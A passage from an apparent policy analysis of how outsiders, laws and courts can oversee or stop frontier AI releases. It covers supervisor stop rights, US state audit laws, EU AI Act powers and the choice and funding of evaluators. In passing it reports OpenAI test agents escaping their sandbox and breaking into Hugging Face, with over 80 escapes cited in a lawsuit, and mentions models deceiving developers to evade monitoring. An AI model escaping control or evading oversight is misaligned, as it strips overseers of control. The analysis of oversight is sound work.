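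The person with the power to order a stop would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them. A shared fund would finance the position, so that no laboratory paid its own supervisor.

Before using the stop, the supervisor would normally take a concern to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The proposal doesn't set the limits, but if they were one, three and seven days, the process could take 11 days. With a release planned for 1 June, a supervisor who found a serious flaw on 20 May would finish these steps on 31 May, but one who found it on 25 May would finish on 5 June, four days after the release.

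For this reason the contract would also need an emergency stop. The supervisor could halt the action immediately for a short period, and only the independent body could extend the halt. The laboratory would have the right to a fast appeal. Anyone who overrode the supervisor would have to publish their name and reasons. The supervisor would also have to record each decision not to act, so others could review it.

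This design has at least two gaps. One is that the third item on the list covers a decision to let agents out, whereas at OpenAI the agents got out by themselves. A supervisor might still argue that staff let them operate outside the sandbox by continuing the evaluation after the 27 June alert. It would be better for the contract to say that an unexplained escape also triggers the stop.

The other gap is the independent body's technical expertise. The body would have the final word on extending an emergency stop, but the researchers outline a small panel that judges whether companies have answered questions about who is in control. The panel would not inspect models or certify that they are safe. It could check that the supervisor had followed the rules, but it would struggle to decide within a week whether a model can break into hospital networks unless it also had technical staff or expert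 advisers.

### Duties, damages and going first

Boards often sign contracts that limit what they can do, such as loans that forbid further borrowing. In 2024 Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also amended its law to let a company promise its shareholders that it won't take specified actions without a named person's consent. Directors might object that they can't hand decisions to an outsider because the law makes the board responsible for running the company, but a supervisor with three defined stops looks more like these limits than like a second board.

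The public benefit form also helps. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, as NDTV Profit notes, so investors could hardly claim that a delay surprised them. OpenAI's directors have an even better defence, because they must ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. A vague contract would be riskier. If the supervisor could stop anything it considered unwise, a court might well find that the directors had given away too much of their authority.

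A wrongful stop could also be expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day. If a new model would have added 5% to daily revenue, holding it back for 30 days would cost the company roughly $270 million. A small independent supervisor couldn't pay that much, and one that feared a lawsuit would probably never use its power.

The contract should therefore protect a supervisor who acts in good faith and on the agreed kind of evidence, and give the company a quick appeal instead of a claim for damages. International standards for bank supervision call for similar legal protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't include this protection in their rules, though they want the contract to state what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts. A company would still need a remedy against a supervisor who acted dishonestly, for example to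 help a rival.

The disadvantage to the first company that signs is harder to deal with, and it is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let the stops on training and release take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed, as many treaties do. If the number were four, the first company could sign in January and lose nothing until the fourth signed in, say, October. Anthropic says it wants the industry to slow down together, and signing such a contract would let it show that it means this while giving up little.

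The weakness is that the fourth company may never sign. But the third stop might not have to wait for that signature, because a developer gains little commercially from letting unapproved agents reach other people's computers. One laboratory could accept that stop alone and learn how often a supervisor uses it.

The researchers also hope that safety will attract customers. A hospital has to defend its decisions to patients, so it may prefer a model whose maker can show who checked it and who could have rejected it. They concede that this works only if buyers ask for that evidence, because otherwise the first company to accept supervision pays for it and gets nothing in return.

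A company that has signed could still withdraw, restructure, or move its work to a country where the contract can't be enforced. The proposed solution is for cloud providers, insurers, investors and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business. Cloud providers have the most leverage, because a laboratory can't train a frontier model without computing power. But Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, according to figures thezvi quotes from The Wall Street Journal. A provider that cut off a customer of this size would also harm its own business. The researchers think that only a law will ultimately bind unwilling companies.

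### What banking and aviation suggest

Rosenbacke and colleagues take their main model from bank supervision, where supervisors ask questions first, then issue warnings, and seldom need to give orders. They suggest, figuratively, that supervisors question or warn a thousand times for every order they give. A laboratory that knows its supervisor can hold a release for 30 days would likewise have a good reason to answer difficult questions promptly.

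Bank supervisors can compare a bank's capital with a published minimum, and if the bank falls short there is little to argue about. AI supervisors have no equally accepted measure of how dangerous a model is. A supervisor who stopped a release because a model completed 40 of 100 mock attacks would face a long argument about whether the attacks were realistic. Setting the limit before anyone runs the test would shorten that argument.

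Supervision by contract also has a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, New York banks settled payments with one another through an association called the clearing house. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined it, published the findings, and suspended or expelled it if it failed the examination. Laws came later, so this is good evidence that competitors can agree to let someone check them.

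The banks had strong reasons to agree, though. A panic at one bank could spread to the others, and a bank that was expelled lost a service it needed. AI developers depend on one another much less. If a supervisor delays one company's model, the company's rivals may gain customers. They would all suffer if a disaster turned the public against AI, but that threat is less immediate than a bank run. The clearing house also had trouble with firms outside it. The panic of 1907 centred on New York's trust companies, most of which were not members.

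The researchers give the example of Credit Suisse, whose Swiss supervisor, FINMA, did not use its strongest powers in time. After the bank collapsed, FINMA said that its powers needed strengthening, so it may have been too cautious, too weak or both. A supervisor's strongest power can also be hard to use, because taking away a bank's licence may cause the collapse that everyone wants to avoid.

An AI supervisor could avoid some of this difficulty by ordering smaller stops. Delaying a release by two weeks would annoy a developer but wouldn't destroy it, so the supervisor might be willing to do it. Even so, a supervisor who had approved ten models in a row would find it awkward to object to the eleventh. Because the supervisor would have to record its decisions not to act, others could see whether it had good reasons or had simply got used to saying yes.

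A regulator's veto can fail to prevent harm when the regulator leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration could refuse to certify the aircraft, but it delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The agency did not fully understand a new flight control system that could push the plane's nose down. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

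Frontier AI companies do most of the testing of their own models, much as Boeing did with its planes. A supervisor with the right to stop releases would need its own engineers and enough access to repeat the important tests.

The regulator also let the 737 MAX keep flying for more than four months after the first crash. An AI model could similarly turn out to be dangerous after its release, and none of the three stops in the proposed contract would cover that case. A fourth stop could let the supervisor suspend access to a model that the company runs on its own servers, but nobody could withdraw a model once the company had published its weights.

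## What can governments compel, and can they stop a release?

A law can bind a developer that would never sign a contract with an outside supervisor. Most of the powers governments now have over frontier AI companies let them demand information. The European Commission can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and a court can order a company to change its practices. But the European, British and American arrangements described here don't require a developer to get a public body's approval before releasing a model.

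The table sorts these powers by what they allow.

| Power | Regime | In force | Who exercises it | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | State emergency office and attorney general | Both |
| Demand information | New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Financial services department and attorney general | Both |
| Require an outside audit | Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | An auditor hired by the developer; the attorney general enforces | Once a year, whatever the release date |
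| Require an outside audit | FRONTIER Act | A bill in Congress | Private verifiers with a government licence | Not yet settled |
| Test a model | UK and US testing institutes | By voluntary agreement | The institutes | Before, if the developer agrees |
| Test a model, order a correction or restrict the market | EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | European Commission | Mostly after |
| Investigate and sue | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Under existing law | The FTC | Mostly after |
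| Sue | California's case against OpenAI | Filed 16 November 2026 | Attorney general; a judge decides | After, but an order could cover future work |
| None | White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | The companies themselves | Both |

### Testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can test a model before release only if the developer lets them. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

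On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out that on his first day in office he had revoked a Biden order that placed requirements on developers. The consultancy EY reports that the administration shelved an earlier draft of the June order after White House officials and the industry raised concerns about its effect on innovation.

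Government testers may have classified knowledge about weapons that private evaluators lack. If CAISI found that a model could break into hospital networks, it could tell the developer and warn the rest of the government. The warning could have some effect, since the government is a large customer and can refuse to buy the model. But the developer could still release the model and decline the next test.

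### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text, which lists four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, and empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works. It will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls. An independent committee of its board will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

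The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In the quoted text, the companies don't promise to publish the auditor's findings or to hold back a model until they have fixed a problem.

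The board committee could be the most useful part, because it lets an auditor report problems to someone other than management. Its members would still be company directors, though, and the Accord gives outsiders no role in choosing them. OpenAI says its agreements with embedded evaluators support its commitments under the Accord, so the document has at least given companies something to cite.

A voluntary promise can also have legal consequences. Consumer protection laws often forbid companies from misleading the public, so a company that announced an independent audit and never held one might be sued. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

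### What the states make developers disclose

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws requiring some disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley describes both as mainly disclosure laws. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model by the time they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents.

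In June 2025, the New York legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act that prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and the legislature later agreed on amendments that removed this ban and brought the law much closer to California's. The original version wouldn't have required developers to get permission for a release either, but it would have given the attorney general legal grounds to challenge a release because it was dangerous. Under the amended law, she has to find a missing document, a false statement or a broken promise.

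Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in early July 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), it is very similar to the other two laws but also requires an outside audit. The law's strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

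The Illinois law has a filing requirement that gives the state little power to stop a model. From January 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contact people, but not whether the model is safe. The penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year.

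The duty to report incidents also has gaps. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

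The Hugging Face break-in might therefore not have qualified. Nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the required way, and whether a test of hacking skills was designed to provoke deception. A state that wants to learn of warning signs before a disaster would need a wider definition, perhaps one that includes any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers.

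Illinois's reporting requirements cover models that the public never sees. Large developers must send the state's emergency management agency confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, though a developer can propose another reasonable schedule. The agency may learn about a dangerous prototype, but the Act gives it no power to order the company to stop using it.

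### How an audit can change a decision

An audit can affect a release if someone with power over the release reads a bad finding in time and has a reason to act on it. Illinois's law only partly provides for this.

The developer hires the auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on site and forbid it to take notes away.

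The auditor then checks whether the developer has followed the law, including its own safety framework, not whether its models are safe. Before the bill passed, the law firm Akerman called it "intentionally modest" for this reason. A company that promised to test every model for hacking skills might fail the audit if it skipped one, but it would be much harder to fault if it had promised only to test "as appropriate."

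The auditor's report goes first to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it must also send to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Even if these officials ask to see the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. They might get the full text by other means, such as a court case, and the Act exempts any such copy from public records requests.

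A bad audit doesn't trigger a penalty on its own, but if it shows that the developer broke its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These fines are small for the largest companies. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The embarrassment of a published report would probably matter more to them than the fines.

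### What the EU can order

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority more direct power. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and they may learn this before training ends.

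Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether a developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to run the test. A scientific panel of independent experts can't stop a release, but it can alert the AI Office to a particular risk, which may lead to such a test.

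Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard first and can challenge the decision in court.

The EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require developers to use outside evaluators. Under the voluntary code of practice, signatories should have qualified, independent outsiders test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. In the latter case, they have to account for the added uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter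 on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but every developer still has to obey the Act.

Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it in Europe, with a short extension in some cases. They include the outside evaluators' reports or explain why there are none. This lets a public authority that can restrict the model read the evaluators' work, which Illinois does not guarantee.

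The Commission's powers mainly cover models on the European market, and the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches that market. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in, so it might well have fallen outside these powers. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### One bad finding under both laws

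Suppose an outside reviewer tests a developer's safeguards in spring 2028. The developer has promised in its safety framework that its filters will stop at least 95% of requests for help breaking into hospital networks. On 20 May, the reviewer finds that they stop only half. The developer disputes the test and still plans to release the model on 1 June.

In Illinois, the finding appears in the annual audit. The developer receives the report on 20 May and has until 19 June to publish a redacted version, so it can release the model more than two weeks before the state or the public learns about the flaw. The attorney general may then sue the developer for breaking its promise. If she wins, the developer pays at most $1 million for a first violation. The Act doesn't provide for an order to withdraw the model, although she could seek one under another law.

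The developer could even avoid the fine by changing its promise, because the law relies on the developer to set the standard. If it lowered the required figure from 95% to 50% on 31 May, it could release the model the next day and would have 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons. This would look terrible, and the attorney general might argue that the company had misled people before it published the change.

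In the EU, the developer's report on the model should give the AI Office the evaluator's finding by 1 June. The officials may already know about the model, but the developer doesn't have to wait for their reply before releasing it. Suppose they spend June reading the documents, July repeating the test and August hearing the developer's objections. On 1 September the Commission orders the developer to fix the filters or withdraw the model from Europe.

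The developer would risk a large fine by ignoring the order. It could also settle the matter earlier by offering to fix the filters, and the Commission could make that promise binding. But by the time of the order, Europeans would have been using the model for three months. The developer could still cut off access if it ran the model on its own servers, but withdrawal would achieve little if it had published the weights.

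The Commission might act faster in an emergency, and a developer that expected trouble might delay the release voluntarily. The Commission's effort could also fail. The code names cyberattacks as one of the systemic risks developers must assess, but officials would have to show that weak filters on this model created a serious risk for Europe as a whole. A company's experts could contest that for a long time. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it would handle such a dispute.

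An audit law would have more influence over releases if it required the auditor to send serious findings to the state and the developer on the same day, and required the developer to wait 30 days before releasing the affected model. In the example, the attorney general would hear about the filters on 20 May and have until 19 June to go to court. The state would have time to respond to a bad report without needing the power to approve every model.

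### Bills that would license the auditors

A bill in the US Congress would give the government more influence over auditors. The FRONTIER Act, which House members from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026, would require frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo independent review. Its requirements would vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

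The reviewers would be private organisations licensed by the government. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this model, explains that reviewers could compete and improve their methods, and that the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. A reviewer would then have a reason to satisfy the state as well as its client. The threat of revocation would have to be credible, though, because developers might otherwise prefer the least demanding reviewer.

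Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". In the hospital example, a verifier could find on 20 May that the filters were weak, but officials might not be able to act because nobody could show that an attack was about to happen. By the time someone could show this, an order might come too late to help.

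The FRONTIER Act comes from a larger proposal that would also override some state laws on how developers build models. The override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. According to the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, the federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In mid-September the bill was still in committee. Its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and said Congress could combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December.

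OpenAI has endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company might reasonably prefer one national audit to several state ones. The measure's sponsors should check that it doesn't replace a stronger state duty on developers with a weaker federal one.

California legislators have proposed two other approaches to AI auditing. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model would get a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. That would encourage companies to seek certification without requiring it, but if a private body certified a model by mistake, people harmed by the model could lose a way to claim compensation. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would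 let people report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill would let an auditor hold up a release.

The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill introduced in Congress in July, would require some developers to keep a way of turning their systems off (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). Technical control depends on having such a mechanism, but the requirement would have made little difference on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation and chose to let it run.

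### Investigations and lawsuits

Governments can also use laws that aren't specific to AI. The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, can order companies to hand over documents and can sue them for unfair or deceptive practices. It often settles these cases on terms the company must follow for many years or face fines. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An investigation can lead to a lawsuit or a settlement, but it doesn't itself restrict a model.

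California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He had already reached an agreement with the company about its governance in 2025. Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

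California makes two legal claims against OpenAI, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by allowing agents to enter other organisations' systems. The second is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, one that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. A judge may therefore have to weigh the risks and benefits of an internal test, which companies have so far mostly done themselves.

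According to International Business Times UK, the state's complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which agents escaped OpenAI's control in tests, all of which OpenAI reported to the attorney general. Nobody has confirmed that each one was a cyberattack, but the figure shows that an official investigation can make such incidents public. The public might not have heard about them if they had appeared only in a confidential summary to a state agency.

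California wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, for a total of $400,000 from the two OpenAI entities named in the suit. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person OpenAI had misled as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

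The most important request is for a court order requiring the company to change its practices. It might, for example, forbid OpenAI to test hacking skills in an environment that an independent expert hasn't checked. The order would apply before the next test and cover models that OpenAI never means to release, which the European power to withdraw a model might not cover. This would come close to a stop right, but a judge would hold it and could use it only within the terms of the order.

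OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on any of the claims. A trial could take years, but a judge can order temporary restrictions sooner if the state asks for them and shows good reason.

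### Where the public comes in

The public has few direct rights in these regimes. Illinois will let anyone report a critical safety incident, but while the state must review reports from developers, it can choose whether to review those from the public. A person who noticed a model attacking a hospital could alert officials but couldn't make them investigate.

People in the EU can complain to a national authority if they believe someone has broken the AI Act. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain directly to the AI Office. Both routes can draw attention to a problem, but most people will learn about it only after the model is in use. The public had more influence over the code of practice, since nearly 1,000 people and organizations, including civil society groups and academics, took part in the drafting. They could comment on what external evaluation should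 involve before any particular model was at issue, but their role was still consultative because independent experts wrote the final text.

The Illinois law doesn't let private citizens sue over violations, but it doesn't affect their other legal rights. A hospital could still sue a developer for negligence if a model damaged its systems. The hospital would have to pay its lawyers and prove that the developer was responsible, and it would probably have to wait until the damage was done.

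State attorneys general can sue on behalf of people who couldn't afford to bring a case. The Associated Press reported that at least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harmed children and gave dangerous advice. Voters in California and Illinois elect their attorney general, so they have some indirect influence over whether the state brings such a case. People who live elsewhere, including most users of these models, have only weak influence.

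### The case for legal powers

The law can apply to all competing developers at once, which is the best reason to use it. If every developer must wait 30 days after a serious audit finding, a company no longer loses customers just for being careful. Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because it feared falling behind, so a shared rule would remove much of its objection to pausing.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three state laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer their models throughout the country. A company is unlikely to run separate safety programmes for different states.

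A law is also harder to withdraw from than a voluntary agreement. OpenAI can refuse to extend an evaluator's contract, but it can't opt out of an audit in Illinois while it does business there. Such laws can win support from both parties. SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

### The case against them

Lawmakers move more slowly than AI developers. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect about a year and a half later. Illinois's first audits begin in 2028, and the state's own first report on safety incidents is due in January 2029. Developers may have replaced their models several times by then. This is a good argument against writing detailed tests into a statute, as Fathom also believes. It is a weaker argument against a general power to delay a release, because officials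 could use that power on models nobody had thought of when the law passed.

Expertise is a harder problem, because a regulator that wants to check a model's hacking skills needs the same specialists as AI companies, which usually pay much more. Illinois gives much of the work to an emergency management agency and leaves the technical checking to private auditors. The European Commission can hire independent experts, but it may still struggle to review several developers at once. Officials who don't understand the models they review might approve a dangerous one or block a safe one. Regulators could start with a narrow power to delay models that fail an agreed test, and take on broader judgments once they have the staff.

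Political pressure can make regulators too lenient or too harsh. The administration shelved an earlier draft before issuing the June executive order, and an official with the power to stop releases would face the same lobbying with much more money at stake. California has a direct financial interest in the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state attracted $366 billion in AI venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, so dependence on an industry doesn't always make officials timid. A government could also misuse the power to stop releases against a company it disliked. Published reasons, time limits and a quick appeal to a court would reduce this risk, as they would for a private supervisor.

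Even a well-drafted law has limited reach outside the country or bloc that passed it. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from Europe, but hackers elsewhere could still use it to attack a European hospital. Strict rules might also encourage developers to train their models in other places. The United States is in a better position than most countries because many of the leading developers are based there, but an American law couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights. To prevent that, governments would need to agree on common rules and find a way to check that each country was enforcing them.

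## Which outsiders should hold the power, and who should choose and pay them?

Any shared rule on dangerous models needs a limit on risk and someone to check each model against it. Checking is technical work, but setting the limit is mostly a matter of values, because it depends on how much danger people will accept and who would suffer if something went wrong. Debates about outside oversight often treat the two tasks as one, so a company that hires good evaluators can seem to have dealt with both.

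### Expertise and acceptable risk

Suppose evaluators conclude that there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it would help criminals shut down hospitals. Whether the developer should release it depends on how bad that would be compared with holding back a model that turns out to be safe. A simple way to weigh the two, offered only as an illustration, is:

Hold the model if P(dangerous) > D / (D + M)

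Here D is the loss from holding back a safe model and M is the harm from releasing a dangerous one. A hospital patient might think M is 20 times as large as D, and would hold back any model with more than a 4.8% chance (1 in 21) of being dangerous. A developer that loses sales during every delay might think M is only twice D, and would accept a chance of up to 33%. The two can agree that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and still disagree about releasing it, and more testing won't settle that disagreement.

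Evaluators, government testing institutes, academics and specialists such as the engineers who run hospital networks have the best claim to estimate the 10%. The people who would bear the harm or go without the benefits should decide how M compares with D, either themselves or through representatives they elect, because expertise gives no special claim to make that judgment. They include patients, hospital staff and customers who want the model. People in other countries may face the same risk but have no vote where the developer is based.

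Evaluators can't avoid value judgments altogether. They might only be able to say that the chance of harm is between 2% and 20%, when whoever sets the limit would release the model at 2% and hold it at 20%. If the evaluators report a single figure, they make part of the decision themselves. Publishing the range leaves the decision to whoever sets the limit.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that a wider part of society, including government, academia and civil society, should set the limits. The risks fall on everyone, they write, so companies shouldn't be the only ones deciding what is safe enough. Food and drug makers don't have the final say on the safety of their own products. Under commitments that leading AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, outsiders contribute to the limits only through "input from trusted actors".

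The same researchers want limits to include a margin of safety, because tests are imprecise. Google already has something like this, an early warning threshold for cyberattacks set below the level it treats as critical. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed that threshold. Deciding how wide the margin should be also takes more than expertise.

A citizens' panel could set the limit without judging technical evidence, because it could take the evaluators' estimate as given. This addresses the usual objection to public control, that laypeople can't judge such evidence. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen Irish citizens heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners about abortion and recommended a change to the constitution. Voters approved the change in 2018 by about two to one.

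AI risk may be harder for such a panel to judge, because few people grasp small probabilities intuitively. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is almost the same as a risk of 1 in 100 over a century, but the first sounds negligible and the second sounds worrying. Whoever writes the briefing could sway the panel by choosing which figure to present. Newman and colleagues don't settle whether ordinary citizens should take part, since the groups they name could all send specialists.

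### Choosing the outsiders

| Who chooses | Competence | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | High, if it wants a serious test | Weak: it can favour lenient reviewers and drop strict ones | Weak outside the company |
| The company, from a licensed pool | At least what the licence requires | Better, but reviewers still compete for clients | Moderate: officials set the entry rules |
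| A public body | Depends on whether it can recognise and attract specialists | Strong against the company, weaker against the government | Strong at home, weak abroad |
| Lot | Ordinary: members need briefing and time | Strong: nobody knows in advance whom to lobby | Strong on questions of value, though nobody voted for them |
| Election within affected groups | Mixed: voters may pick a specialist or a good campaigner | Strong against the company, but members answer to their voters | Strong within the group, if enough people vote |

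Companies currently choose their own evaluators, which experts say raises concerns about independence, according to Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The problem can arise even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose five evaluators would put the chance that a model is dangerous at 2%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 15%. A company that knows their habits can hire the one who would say 2%, and the public will see a sincere estimate well below the average of 6.8%.

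A licensed pool removes the worst evaluators but still lets the company shop around among the rest. The FRONTIER Act would create such a pool and, according to a piece in Fortune (2026), turn independent verification into a field of its own, with engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Insurers could be useful allies because they lose money when a reviewer misses something, but they currently have no trusted outside assessment to use in pricing catastrophic risk.

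A public body could stop developers from shopping for reviewers by assigning them from the pool at random. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own auditors, provide some evidence for this. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them a fixed fee from a central pool and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The result suggests that who hires the auditor matters a great deal, although the experiment changed several things at once and factory emissions are much easier to recheck than an AI model.

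Choosing outsiders by lottery or election works better for deciding what risk is acceptable than for technical review. A group that makes up 1% of the population has a 13% chance of having nobody on a random panel of 200, so organisers may need to reserve places for groups who face an unusual risk. If only 3% of a million hospital workers voted in an election, any organisation that could mobilise 15,001 of them could choose the winner. A company might be able to do that by spending money on campaigning.

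These methods can be combined. A panel chosen partly by lot could propose the limit, an elected legislature could adopt it, and a public body could assign qualified reviewers to check each model. The reviewers wouldn't need a mandate from voters because they wouldn't decide what risk people should bear.

### Who pays

Choosing overseers fairly achieves little if the company can cut off their funding. Rosenbacke and colleagues use NASA as their standard, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts. They suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They cite Arthur Andersen as a warning. The accounting firm earned millions from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and collapsed along with it.

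#### Direct fees

A developer can pay its evaluator, as Anthropic pays Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic chose to pay Accenture itself because the work was urgent, but said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

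The fee may matter less than the companies' other business with each other. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but a damaging report could hurt a product it sells to its own clients. Accenture also has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it made a similar deal with OpenAI a week before the one with Anthropic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025).

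Anthropic named Accenture on the same day that the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, and Accenture appears to fail the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. Under Anthropic's own narrower criteria, published in October, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, so a large business partner could still qualify.

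The letter rules out payments that depend on the findings, but not direct fees. An evaluator with a $2 million contract could still be paid in full for a harsh report and then lose the next year's contract. The signatories try to prevent this by asking for funding that continues after unflattering results. They don't say who should choose the evaluators, and the letter seems to leave that choice to the companies.

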